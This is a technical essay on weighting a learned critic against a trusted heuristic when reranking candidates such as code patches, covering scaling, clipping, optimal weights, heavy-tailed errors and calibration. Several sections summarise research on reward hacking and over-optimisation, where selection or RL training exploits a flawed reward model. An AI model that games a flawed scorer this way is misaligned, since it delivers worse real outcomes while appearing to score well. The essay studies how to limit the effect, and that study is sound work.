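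The usual fix in search is min–max scaling, which turns each score into

(score − lowest in pool) ÷ (highest in pool − lowest in pool)

*Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) does this to an unbounded keyword score before mixing it with a neural score between 0 and 1. If we do the same to the critic's scores, B is exactly 1 in every pool where those scores are not all equal, so any weight below m prevents overrides.

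Min–max scaling stretches the critic's scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, however close together they are. If three patches score 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, they become 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives the critic as much influence as it would have on a pool with scores from 0.1 to 0.9. Setting the weight to m/B separately for each pool has the same defect, because multiplying by m and dividing by the pool's range amounts to min–max scaling. This is a reason to prefer the limit of 2 for the five patches, which came from the nominal range, to the looser 2.9.

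An extreme score causes the opposite problem. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) warns that simple scaling methods are sensitive to outliers and to the length of the list. If an unbounded critic gives patch E a score of 10 instead of 1.0, min–max scaling shrinks patch B's lead over A on the critic's score from 0.57 to 0.04. At a weight of 1, that lead no longer makes up for the two tests that A passes and B fails, so the system picks A again. Patch E still cannot win, but its score stops the critic from settling the near-tie between A and B.

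The choice of scaling matters when a single weight is fixed in advance and must give a guarantee for every pool. Bruch and colleagues show that any linear scaling of a set of scores can produce the same ranking as any other if the weight is adjusted to match. This is correct for a single query, and tuning the weight may remove much of the difference in practice. But the matching weight varies from query to query, and a weight fixed in advance can't be adjusted for each one.

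Another common method is to standardise the scores by subtracting the pool's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardised scores have no fixed limit, although most lie between −2 and 2. A single score can be as much as √(N−1) standard deviations above the average, or about 10 in a pool of 100, if all the other scores are equal. The range can reach √(2N), or about 14, if one score is far above the rest and another is equally far below.

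For 100 normally distributed scores, the range is usually around 5. A developer who had only seen such pools might protect a margin of 2 with a weight just under 0.4. This protection is meant for cases where the critic wildly overrates one candidate, but it fails if the critic scores the rest alike, because that candidate then gains four points on the others, twice the margin. To be safe for every pool of 100, the weight would have to be below 0.14, and larger pools would need smaller weights.

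Clipping avoids both problems. The developer sets a lowest and a highest allowed score and moves any score outside these limits to the nearer one. The range cannot exceed the distance between the limits, whatever is in the pool. With limits of 0 and 1, patch E's score of 10 becomes 1, patch B keeps its lead of 0.4 over A, and at a weight of 1 patch B wins again.

Statisticians use a similar idea to limit the effect of bad measurements on an average. In the 1960s Peter Huber proposed an estimate that counts ordinary measurements as usual but stops a measurement's influence from growing beyond a set distance from the estimate. A single extreme measurement can then move the result only slightly, a property called bounded influence. Clipping the critic similarly bounds its influence on the heuristic's ranking.

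If the critic's scores for the five patches were capped at 0.3, every patch would reach the cap and the critic would have no effect on the ranking. One way to avoid this is to clip each candidate's critic-score lead over the heuristic's favourite instead of its raw score. If that lead is capped at k, the winner's heuristic score can be at most λk below the favourite's, and the critic can still separate candidates that it scores close to the favourite. Another option is a smooth S-shaped curve, which keeps different scores distinct but squeezes extreme ones close together.

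Some evidence that caps work comes from training language models, where over-optimisation is also a problem. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested different ceilings on the critic's score while a model learned to maximise it. Lower ceilings substantially reduced over-optimisation. A tenfold increase in the penalty for drifting away from the original model had a similar effect, lowering the critic's score but raising the model's win rate in comparisons. S-shaped caps centred on the model's starting level consistently beat uncentred ones, and shifting the curve to the right led to slow early progress and then over-optimisation. The size of these effects may not carry over to reranking, because a reranker chooses once from a fixed pool, while training optimises against the critic thousands of times.

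### What the protection costs

A cap on the critic limits how much a good critic can help as well as how much a bad one can harm. Computer scientists have studied this trade-off in algorithms that receive advice from a predictor of unknown quality. They call an algorithm consistent if it does well when the advice is right, and robust if it still does acceptably when the advice is wrong.

The standard example is ski rental. Renting skis costs 1 a day and buying them costs, say, 100, but the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than twice the ideal amount. With a perfect forecast, the skier could either buy on the first day or always rent, and pay the ideal amount. But if the skier trusts a forecast of a short season and it is wrong, the rent can grow without limit.

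Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) found a compromise in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper. Their rule has a caution setting, r, between 0 and 1. If the forecast is for a season long enough to justify buying, the skier buys on day 100r. Otherwise the skier waits until day 100/r to buy. The cost is at most (1 + r) times the ideal when the forecast is right, and at most (1 + 1/r) times the ideal whatever the forecast.

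With r at 0.5, a skier who expects a long season buys on day 50 and pays 149 in total. That is about 50% more than the ideal cost of 100 if the season is long, but nearly three times the ideal cost of 50 if the season ends that day. Setting r to 0.1 reduces the overpayment to at most 10% when the forecast is correct, but a wrong forecast can cost up to 11 times the ideal.

Choosing the buying day at random lowers both limits. At r = 0.5, they fall from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.61, with costs averaged over the random choice. Lowering one limit still raises the other. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) studies how good such a trade-off can be.

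The hybrid score has a trade-off of the same kind, and we can work it out from the earlier derivation. Suppose the critic is perfect, so that c = ku for some constant k. The pick P has at least as high a total as the best candidate T, so

λk(u(T) − u(P)) ≤ h(P) − h(T)

The heuristic is off by at most ε on each candidate, so the right-hand side is at most 2ε − (u(T) − u(P)). Rearranging gives

u(T) − u(P) ≤ 2ε/(1 + λk)

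For a heuristic that is within one point on a ten-point scale, and a critic with scores from 0 to 1 (so k is 0.1), the largest possible losses are:

| Weight (λ) | Perfect critic | Worst possible critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 (the whole scale) |

Whether a critic is worth using depends on how often it is right about close pairs, since real critics are neither perfect nor as bad as possible. Judged by worst cases alone, the critic seems a poor choice, because a weight of 2 reduces the largest loss by 0.3 if the critic is perfect and increases it by 2 if the critic is as bad as possible.

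The cap can also prevent the critic from correcting a serious mistake by the heuristic. Suppose the only correct patch fails 25 of 100 tests because those tests are faulty, which puts it 2.5 points behind a broken patch that passes all 100. At a weight of 2, the correct patch loses even if the critic scores it 1 and the broken patch 0.

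## What weight gives the best result on average?

A weight below m/B prevents overrides however bad the critic is, but the best weight on average depends on how closely each score follows true value.

Correlation measures how closely a scorer's output tracks true value, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). We write ρh for the heuristic's correlation with true value and ρc for the critic's. If scores and true values are jointly normal, a scorer with a correlation of 0.6 orders a random pair of candidates correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for a correlation of 0.1. The main example below combines a heuristic with ρh = 0.6 and a critic with ρc = 0.1.

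### Why a small weight costs little

We rescale h, c and u to each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume for now that the heuristic and critic scores are uncorrelated. In the five-patch pool, the standard deviation is about 2.6 for the heuristic scores and about 0.25 for the critic scores, so the earlier weight of 1 on the raw scores corresponds to a weight of about 0.1 on the rescaled scores.

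1. The variance of h + λc is 1 + λ², because the variances of uncorrelated scores add.
2. Its covariance with true value is ρh + λρc.
3. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the hybrid score's correlation with true value:

(ρh + λρc) / √(1 + λ²)

With normal distributions, the pick's expected true value is this correlation times the average distance of the pool's top score above the mean. That distance is 1.16 standard deviations for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Pool size changes only this multiplier, so the same weight is best for every pool size.

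When λ is small, the correlation is approximately

ρh + λρc − ½ρhλ²

The middle term is the gain from the critic's information. The last term is the loss from dilution, since the critic's noise makes the heuristic a smaller part of the total. Halving the weight halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter, so any critic with a positive correlation helps at a small enough weight. An uninformative critic at a weight of 0.1 reduces the heuristic's benefit by only 0.5%.

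The correlation peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when ρc(1 + λ²) = λ(ρh + λρc). The terms in λ²ρc cancel, leaving

best weight = ρc/ρh

At this weight the correlation is √(ρh² + ρc²). To find the weight at which the hybrid only matches the heuristic, we set the correlation equal to ρh and square both sides:

break-even weight = 2ρhρc / (ρh² − ρc²)

This applies when ρc is positive and below ρh. For a weak critic, the break-even weight is only slightly more than twice the best weight. If the critic is at least as good as the heuristic, the hybrid beats the heuristic at every positive weight.

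The table gives the hybrid's correlation with true value for a heuristic at 0.6 and four different critics.

| Weight (λ) | ρc = 0.5 | ρc = 0.1 | ρc = 0 | ρc = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.587 |
| 0.17 | 0.675 | **0.608** | 0.592 | 0.575 |
| 0.34 | 0.729 | 0.600 | 0.568 | 0.536 |
| 0.83 | **0.781** | 0.526 | 0.462 | 0.398 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.495 | 0.424 | 0.354 |
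| Critic alone | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.100 |

The critic at 0.1 helps most with a weight of 0.17, but even then it adds very little. At a weight of 0.34, the hybrid does no better than the heuristic alone. If true values have a standard deviation of two points, the heuristic's pick from a pool of 20 is on average 2.24 points better than a random candidate, and the best hybrid's pick is 2.27 points better. At a weight of 1, the hybrid's advantage over a random candidate drops to 1.85 points. The critic alone gives an advantage of 0.37 points.

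A critic with a correlation of −0.1 ranks the worse of two candidates higher slightly more often than not. At a weight of 0.17, it lowers the combined score's correlation by 0.025, about three times what a critic at +0.1 adds. A developer who can't tell which of the two they have therefore gains on average from that weight only if they are more than 75% sure the critic is the good one. At a fixed weight, the result is linear in ρc, so the developer can put the probability-weighted average of the plausible correlations into the formula. At 75% confidence, that average is 0.05, which gives a best weight of 0.08.

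With a good critic (ρc at 0.5), the same cautious weight of 0.17 achieves only about two-fifths of the available gain. If the five-patch pool is typical, the best weight for this critic would be about 8.6 in the original units, more than four times the limit of 2 that prevents overrides. For the weak critic it would be 1.7, just below the limit.

### When the critic echoes the heuristic

Critics and heuristics often respond to the same features of a candidate. If their scores have a correlation of r, the variance of the total becomes 1 + 2rλ + λ², and the same derivation gives

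best weight = (ρc − rρh) / (ρh − rρc)

The term rρh is the correlation the critic would have with true value if it were only a noisy copy of the heuristic. Such a critic therefore gets a weight of zero, and other critics get a positive weight only if their correlation with true value is higher than rρh. The formula assumes ρh > rρc. The break-even weight also shrinks, to 2ρh(ρc − rρh)/(ρh² − ρc²).

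The next table keeps the heuristic at 0.6 and the critic at 0.5, and changes only the correlation between them.

| Correlation between scorers (r) | Best weight | Hybrid's correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.781 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.687 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.643 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.601 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | 0.607 |

At an r of 0.8, adding the critic barely helps, although the critic alone is almost as good as the heuristic. For the weak critic in the main example, the best weight reaches zero at a much lower r, 0.17.

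A negative weight means that, among candidates with equal heuristic scores, the ones the critic prefers tend to be slightly worse. This can happen when the two scorers share most of their errors. Acting on a weight of −0.27 would be risky, because it comes from a small difference between correlations that are hard to measure precisely. Using a weight of zero instead loses only 0.007 here.

Patches are a likely place for this problem, because a critic trained on test results may add little to a count of passed tests.

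### When a few errors are enormous

A correlation summarises the whole pool, but the pick comes from the top of the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula for the pick's expected true value that doesn't require normal distributions. The formula takes the average true value of candidates at each score percentile q, from 0 to 1, and weights it by Nq^(N−1), where N is the pool size. In a pool of 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, which is where the blind-spot critic goes wrong.

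The danger is greatest when the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains how this differs from normal errors. If a normally distributed quantity is at least 4 standard deviations above average, the chance that it is at least 5 above is less than 1%. Very high totals therefore usually combine a fairly good candidate with a fairly large error. If the chance of exceeding x instead falls as 1/x³, that chance is 51%. A very high total then usually contains one enormous part, which is the error if errors have the heavier tail.

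*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a precise version of this for a score that is true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the expected true value of the candidates that qualify falls back to the ordinary average as the required score rises.

A small weight delays this result in a hybrid but can't prevent it, because multiplying the critic's errors by 0.17 makes each one smaller without changing the shape of the tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) points out that the largest of N normal scores grows only as √(2 log N), while the largest of N heavy-tailed scores grows differently. For a tail of 1/x³, the typical largest error grows as the cube root of N. The table compares the largest errors in the two cases,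 in standard deviations.

| Pool size | Best heuristic score | Typical largest critic error | That error times 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 22 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 100 | 17 |

The largest error matches the best heuristic score at about 12,000 candidates. Halving the weight raises that number to about 145,000. In a pool of a million, the most overrated candidate will almost always win, however poor its heuristic score.

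Coding agents rarely produce more than a few dozen attempts, so their risk is an occasional bad pick. At a weight of 0.17, the critic's error must be about 12 standard deviations to overcome a two-point lead on the rescaled heuristic. With the 1/x³ tail, about one in 80 pools of 20 attempts contains an error that large, but with normally distributed errors practically none would.

Clipping the critic's scores removes the tail, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe. But they warn that clipping does harm when true value itself has a heavy tail. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

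The limited evidence suggests that many critics don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A lack of heavy tails in the scores suggests that the errors lack them too, but doesn't prove it.

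*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt, using only the highest scores in the pool. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, but it can't distinguish a long tail of excellent answers from one of overrated answers. When Gui and colleagues used the spread of the top scores to predict where a smaller pool would help, their predictions were worse than chance.

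A pool of N also can't reveal faults much rarer than one in N. In simulations with pools of up to 512, Gui and colleagues found that when errors were clearly heavy-tailed, selection eventually got worse as the pool grew. This happened at every correlation they tried, and a higher correlation only moved the decline to larger pools. With a milder heavy tail, results kept improving up to 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline for that tail too.

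### When errors depend on quality

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Errors with light tails should never cause this if they are independent of true value, so Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because the errors depend on true value.

Even a critic that scores the best candidates perfectly can fail this way. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are normally distributed and the critic makes errors only on candidates within one standard deviation of the average, with those errors also normal and having a standard deviation of 2. Candidates scored without error almost never reach the very highest scores, so those scores go to overrated middling candidates, and extreme selection returns candidates of average quality.

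For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues estimate the pool size at which the trouble starts. Suppose that correct answers have a higher average score, but that the scores of incorrect answers are more spread out. If both follow normal distributions, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

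The crossover only roughly indicates the pool size at which accuracy peaks. If a critic's scores average 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the crossover comes at a pool of about 7. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.25 instead, it comes at about 3,000.

The same formula works for a hybrid score. Suppose we add a heuristic to the critic whose crossover was at 7. The heuristic's errors are independent of the critic's, and it also separates the two averages by 1, but its standard deviation is 1 for both kinds of answer. With a critic weight of 1, the crossover moves to more than half a million candidates. With a weight of 0.17, the crossover has over 900 digits. A small weight therefore protects very well against normal errors with unequal spreads, because the critic's extra spread almost vanishes from the total, but it only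 delays over-optimisation when the errors have heavy tails.

Real critics do make uneven errors. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on programming problems, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the pool as a whole. For three of the models, best-of-N on these problems was worse than a random pick, by up to 17 percentage points with 32 answers. In such cases, the heuristic would need nearly all the weight.

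### Which pairs can a critic put in order?

A hybrid uses the critic mainly to settle near-ties, so its accuracy on pairs matters more than its accuracy on single scores. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied this for robots that choose among short sequences of actions. They proved that a critic always orders two candidates correctly if the gap in their true values exceeds its error spread (the largest error in the pool minus the smallest). Their bound also includes a term for what the robot does after the sequence ends, which doesn't apply to a one-off choice such as submitting a patch.

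In the five-patch example, the critic underrates A by 5.5 points and overrates E by 9, so the error spread is at least 14.5. This is more than the ten-point scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any pair. The critic still correctly ranks B above A. When a gap is smaller than the error spread, the order may be right or wrong.

Critics can do much better than this guarantee. Yao and colleagues tested eight action sequences from each of 48 starting points on a simulated walking robot. Their critic's choices captured 87% of the estimated gain available over a random pick. An earlier critic, which could judge only single actions, captured 32%.

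A related bound covers weighted sums. It comes from Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, who train language agents using two predictions of how well a task will go. Suppose that the heuristic's average error on any candidate is at most ε and the critic's is at most η, with both scores on the scale of true value. The hybrid score divided by 1 + λ then has an average error of at most

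(ε + λη) / (1 + λ)

Two candidates are sure to keep their expected order if their true gap is more than twice this amount. If the gap is smaller, the errors can reverse the order. More runs don't help, because averaging reduces random error but leaves any consistent bias.

With ε at 1 and η at 4, the heuristic alone is guaranteed to order a pair correctly if the two scores are more than 2 points apart. Adding the critic raises this threshold to 2.5 points at a weight of 0.1, and to 5 points at a weight of 1. By this measure, a critic less accurate than the heuristic makes the guarantee weaker at any weight. The Gaussian calculation gives the opposite answer for small weights because it assumes that the two scorers' errors are unrelated and often cancel out, while the bound allows for the case where all the errors favour the wrong item.

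Candidates that nearly tie on the heuristic can still differ in true value. If ρh is 0.6, the standard deviation of true value among candidates with identical heuristic scores is 80% of that in the whole pool. This leaves real differences for the critic to detect, although the weak critic at 0.1 would order only about 54% of tied pairs correctly. If ρh is 0.95, the standard deviation among tied candidates is only 31% of the pool's. A critic that works well with a crude heuristic may therefore be of little use with an accurate one, because the differences it has to detect are much smaller.

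A critic's accuracy can also change during a task. Liu, Kai and their co-authors tested conventional critics on text-based household and shopping tasks. They sampled several actions from the same point, continued each one to the end several times, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. The ranking was less accurate when more steps remained, and close to chance at the points furthest from the end, so a weight that works well near the end of a task could be much too large at the beginning.

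## How can the weight be set from measurements?

To use the formula for the best weight, a developer has to measure each scorer's correlation with true value and the correlation between the two scorers. The critic's accuracy on labelled examples kept out of its training can be badly misleading, as Bakshi and Bose showed with simulated robots that search for plans a learned scorer rates highly.

### What harder search did to the robots

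Their planner starts from a cloned policy, a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step it takes the policy's plan for the next 20 actions, makes 256 randomly altered copies and scores them. It then averages the copies, giving higher-scoring ones more weight, and carries out the first action of the average.

A plan's weight is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the search temperature. A τ of 0.01 puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plan. A τ of 3 spreads the weight more evenly, which makes the search weaker, and equal weights amount to no search.

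Two of the tasks used walking robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper, whose scorers each learned from 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. The others used a robot arm, with comparisons from a noisy simulated judge. For the drawer and plate tasks, Bakshi and Bose also compared pairs of clips themselves, without seeing the true return, which is the total reward under the task's own scoring rule. The learned scorers could only estimate this total.

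| Task and labels | Cloned policy | No search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

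The worst loss came from the human labels on the drawer task, where hard search cut the true return by 76%, from 898 to 216. Hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time. The last column shows that search itself usually did not cause the loss. The hopper is the exception, because it often fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon.

Search sometimes helps. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 500, hard search also became safe on the drawer task, but it still cut the return on the plate task from 977 to 319.

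Plain best-of-N had a similar problem. When a scorer trained on 500 comparisons chose among 16 noisy versions of the cloned policy's action, the drawer return was 530, compared with 755 for one noisy action. With a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons, best-of-N beat the single noisy action at every pool size. These results come from small networks in simulation, and most averages are over only 10 or 20 runs.

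### Why accuracy on held-out labels gave no warning

The scorer trained on 500 drawer labels was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons. On the planner's own 256 plans, its scores correlated with true return at only 0.07. If scores and returns are normally distributed, this means it ordered about 52% of pairs correctly.

The two figures describe different kinds of pairs. The held-out comparisons used 50-step clips from recorded runs, where the random noise in the actions ranged from none to a great deal, so many of the pairs were probably easy. The planner's 256 plans all start from the same position and are variations on one plan. Search can also take the robot outside the recorded data. In some runs, the scorer gave high ratings when the arm parked in a corner that never appeared in the recordings.

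A poor result on the labelled data can be just as misleading. The hopper scorer's correlation with true reward was 0.08 on that data but 0.66 on the planner's own proposals.

The human labels gave the highest held-out accuracy, 0.97, but the worst planning. Bakshi and Bose traced the poor planning to the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person could not tell apart. When they put all 300 pairs in their true order and retrained the scorer, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they left out 55 random pairs, but the drawer never opened when they left out the 55 undecided pairs, even with the rest in their true order. Training the scorer required these close pairs, and so does training a critic to break near-ties.

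Combining results from different problems can also hide a failure. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives an example in which two evaluators score three robot policies on three tasks. Across all the tasks, both evaluators' scores correlate at about 0.954 with the real success rates, yet one evaluator picks the best policy on two tasks and the other on none. The correlations for a hybrid must therefore be measured within each candidate pool.

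Viola also calculated how much a decision could lose at a given pooled correlation. With K candidates, a correlation of r guarantees nothing unless 1 − r² is below about 2.92/K, so a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing for pools of 15 or more. Averaging correlations measured within each task gives a similarly loose worst-case bound.

Except in worst cases, ordinary ranking accuracy is useful if it is measured on the right pool. Gui and colleagues tried to predict which combinations of reward model and task would benefit from a smaller pool. Ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well as a measure based only on the top-scoring answers (0.972 against 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But ranking accuracy can still be high when there is a problem at the top of the ranking, as with the blind-spot critic. In one of their simulations, a critic ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly,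 yet larger pools made the results worse.

### What the error spread can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how far the true gain from selection can fall short of the gain in score:

true gain ≥ gain in score − σs

Here σ, the error spread, is the standard deviation of the scorer's mistakes across the pool, and s is the distance moved from equal weights. This distance is zero when every candidate has the same weight, and √(N/k − 1) when the top k of N candidates share the weight equally.

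The gap between the two gains equals the average, over the pool, of each candidate's error times the change in its weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the spread of the errors times the spread of the weight changes, which is σs. The gap reaches σs only if the scorer overrates each candidate in proportion to the extra weight it receives.

The table applies the formula to 256 plans whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, when σ is 0.6.

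| Plans sharing the weight | Gain in score | Distance moved (s) | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 128 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Top 64 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Top 16 | 2.0 | 3.9 | −0.4 |
| Top 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | −6.8 |

The gain in score is at most s times the standard deviation of the scores. So if σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the safest policy is not to search. If σ is smaller, the best guarantee comes from weights proportional to how far each score exceeds a cutoff, with τ set so that τs = σ.

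If we express true value on the scorer's scale, σ equals the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρc²). Any positive correlation then allows some guaranteed gain, but that gain can be tiny. For example, at a correlation of 0.07, σ is 99.8% of the scores' standard deviation.

Bakshi and Bose use a cloned policy as their trusted default, not a scoring rule. Their method measures distance from an even mixture of plans. A robot can carry out an average of plans, but a coding agent can't submit an average of patches. We therefore can't convert τ into a weight for the critic. If we apply the same inequality to a switch from the heuristic's top-ranked candidate to another, the critic's error can favour the switch by up to σ√(2N), or 6.3σ in a pool of 20. This bound doesn't contain λ, so we can't use it to set λ.

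Two parts of the work still apply to a hybrid. First, only errors that vary within the pool matter, so a developer has to measure them on the pool the system will choose from. Second, the calibration method estimates ρc, which is an input to the formula for λ.

### Calibration with 100 ranked pairs

To calibrate the planner, someone ranks 100 pairs of its own proposals from better to worse. The share of pairs that the scorer puts in the same order gives an estimate of its correlation with true value:

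ρc = sin(π(share − 1/2))

The formula assumes normal distributions. A share of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0, and a share of 1 gives a correlation of 1. If the scorer gets 60 of the 100 pairs right, the estimated correlation is sin(0.1π), or 0.31.

At 0.31, σ is 95% of the scores' standard deviation, so the planner hardly searches. If the scores are normally distributed, the planner gives no weight to the lowest-scoring 6% of plans and gives the top plan less than three times the average weight. If the errors are normal too, a plan drawn with these weights is on average 0.18 standard deviations better than a random one, while the top-scoring plan is 0.87 standard deviations better. The rule trades this difference for protection against much worse kinds of error.

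Bakshi and Bose first calibrated the planner using pairs ranked by true return, with five separate sets of 100 pairs per task. The arm then succeeded in all 50 runs on both the drawer and plate tasks, keeping 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's return. Hard search with the same scorers succeeded in 8 and 6 runs out of 10. The calibrated planner's returns of 840 and 959 were still below the 852 and 1,051 it achieved without search. On these tasks, the rule prevented most of the harm but got no benefit from the scorer.

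The calibrated planner had mixed results on tasks where search could help. On the hopper it scored 539, better than the cloned policy's 502. On the cheetah it scored 357, well below the 480 from gentle search and the 521 from a rule that set the temperature automatically without ranked pairs. It achieved only part of the available gain on the window task.

A planner has more reason to be cautious than a system that makes a single choice, because one run contains 150 or 200 decisions. At individual decisions, hard search gained more on average than the worst-case rule in 10 of 13 settings, even when the rule used the true error spread. But hard search's worst decisions lost 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations of true return.

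Ranked pairs are hard to replace with an easier measurement. One alternative is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree, but this underestimated the spread of the errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes.

Who ranks the pairs also matters. When the rankings came from the author whose labels had trained the drawer scorer, the planner gave the scorer too much weight and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded in all 10.

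Part of the problem was that both authors called about 70% of pairs ties. People tend to call a tie when the difference is small, so the pairs they rank are easier than average and the scorer's share comes out too high. When Bakshi and Bose corrected for the number of ties, the first author's rankings also led to 10 successes out of 10.

A labeller's independent mistakes lower the measured correlation and make the rule more conservative. Mistakes that the labeller shares with the scorer can raise the correlation, and ranking more pairs doesn't correct this. So if a critic for patches learned from tests, maintainers' reviews would be a better standard than test results.

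A hundred pairs are also too few to measure a weak critic. If the critic orders 60 of the 100 pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is about 0.05, so the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.58. A critic with a true correlation of 0.1 orders 53.2% of pairs correctly, which is two standard errors above chance only with nearly 1,000 independent pairs. Bakshi and Bose suggest using a lower confidence bound on the share, which reduced the worst losses but also the gains.

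### Measuring the effect of stronger selection

A developer who knows the true value of every candidate in each pool can measure how results change as selection gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called HedgeTune. It tunes the pool size in best-of-N, or the temperature in a softer version that picks candidates at random but favours high scores.

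HedgeTune needs a set of candidates with both critic scores and true values, which the developer collects only once. A stronger but slower judge can supply the true values. The method converts the critic's scores to percentiles and computes the average true value at each percentile. It then finds the setting at which slightly stronger selection would not change the expected true value.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the critic's ranking of the best ones. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-N in pools of about 50 or more summaries.

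They also trained small critics on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, using a larger reward model's scores as true values. Over-optimisation was clearest for critics with less training data or with noise in a quarter of their labels. With a suitable temperature, the result matched the best that best-of-N achieved at any pool size, and largely stayed there as the pool grew. With some critics, true value fell from the start and the best setting was no selection, which in a hybrid would mean a weight of zero.

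Gui and colleagues prove that expected true value changes direction no more often as selection gets stronger than average true value does as the critic's rank rises. Expected true value could change direction twice if the critic is right about good candidates, wrong about very good ones and right again about the very best. Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one peak or trough, which would make the best setting easy to find, but this is too strong as a general claim.

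It is safer to calculate the whole curve of expected results against pool size. Scored pools of 32 candidates are enough to do this for sizes up to 32, but not beyond. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit on pool size and the other half to check it. In the six combinations where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over best-of-32. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was less than 1 point.

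A developer can tune λ in a similar way by replaying logged pools. For each weight on a list, the program recalculates h + λc for every candidate, finds the winner and looks up its true value. This method needs no new candidates and doesn't assume normal distributions. Only candidates that win at some weight need a true value, which in the five-patch example means A, B and E.

### Setting the weight from correlations

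The correlation formula needs fewer labels than a replay, and it has worked in a real hybrid. *RidgeRank* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) ranks document pages by combining a search engine's score with a language model's, after standardising both within each list of candidates. It calculates the weight from the same three correlations, using an equivalent formula. Across 72 combinations of documents, search engine and model, the calculated weights correlated at 0.898 with the weights that worked best.

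In the working system, Yang and Zhao take the correlations from a different document collection in the same benchmark, so they need no labels for the pages they are ranking. The language model's score can have a large weight (it was 85% of the total in one test), but dropping the search engine's score in that test still lowered ranking quality by 2.7 points out of 100.

The exact weight often matters little near the best value. In the same test, nearby weights changed ranking quality by less than half a point. This may help explain why Bruch and colleagues needed only a handful of labelled queries to tune the weight between two search scores.

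Weights calculated from averages and covariances are less reliable when the scores are closely related. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, 2026) combined four language models' scores to choose answers to GSM8K problems, using 200 questions for calibration. On answers from the small model Gemma-3-1B, weights fitted directly to the results raised accuracy from 43.7% to 62.8%. Calculated weights gave only 43.4%, apparently because the covariance matrix was close to having no inverse. On answers from the other three models, the two methods' accuracies differed by no more than about 3 percentage points.

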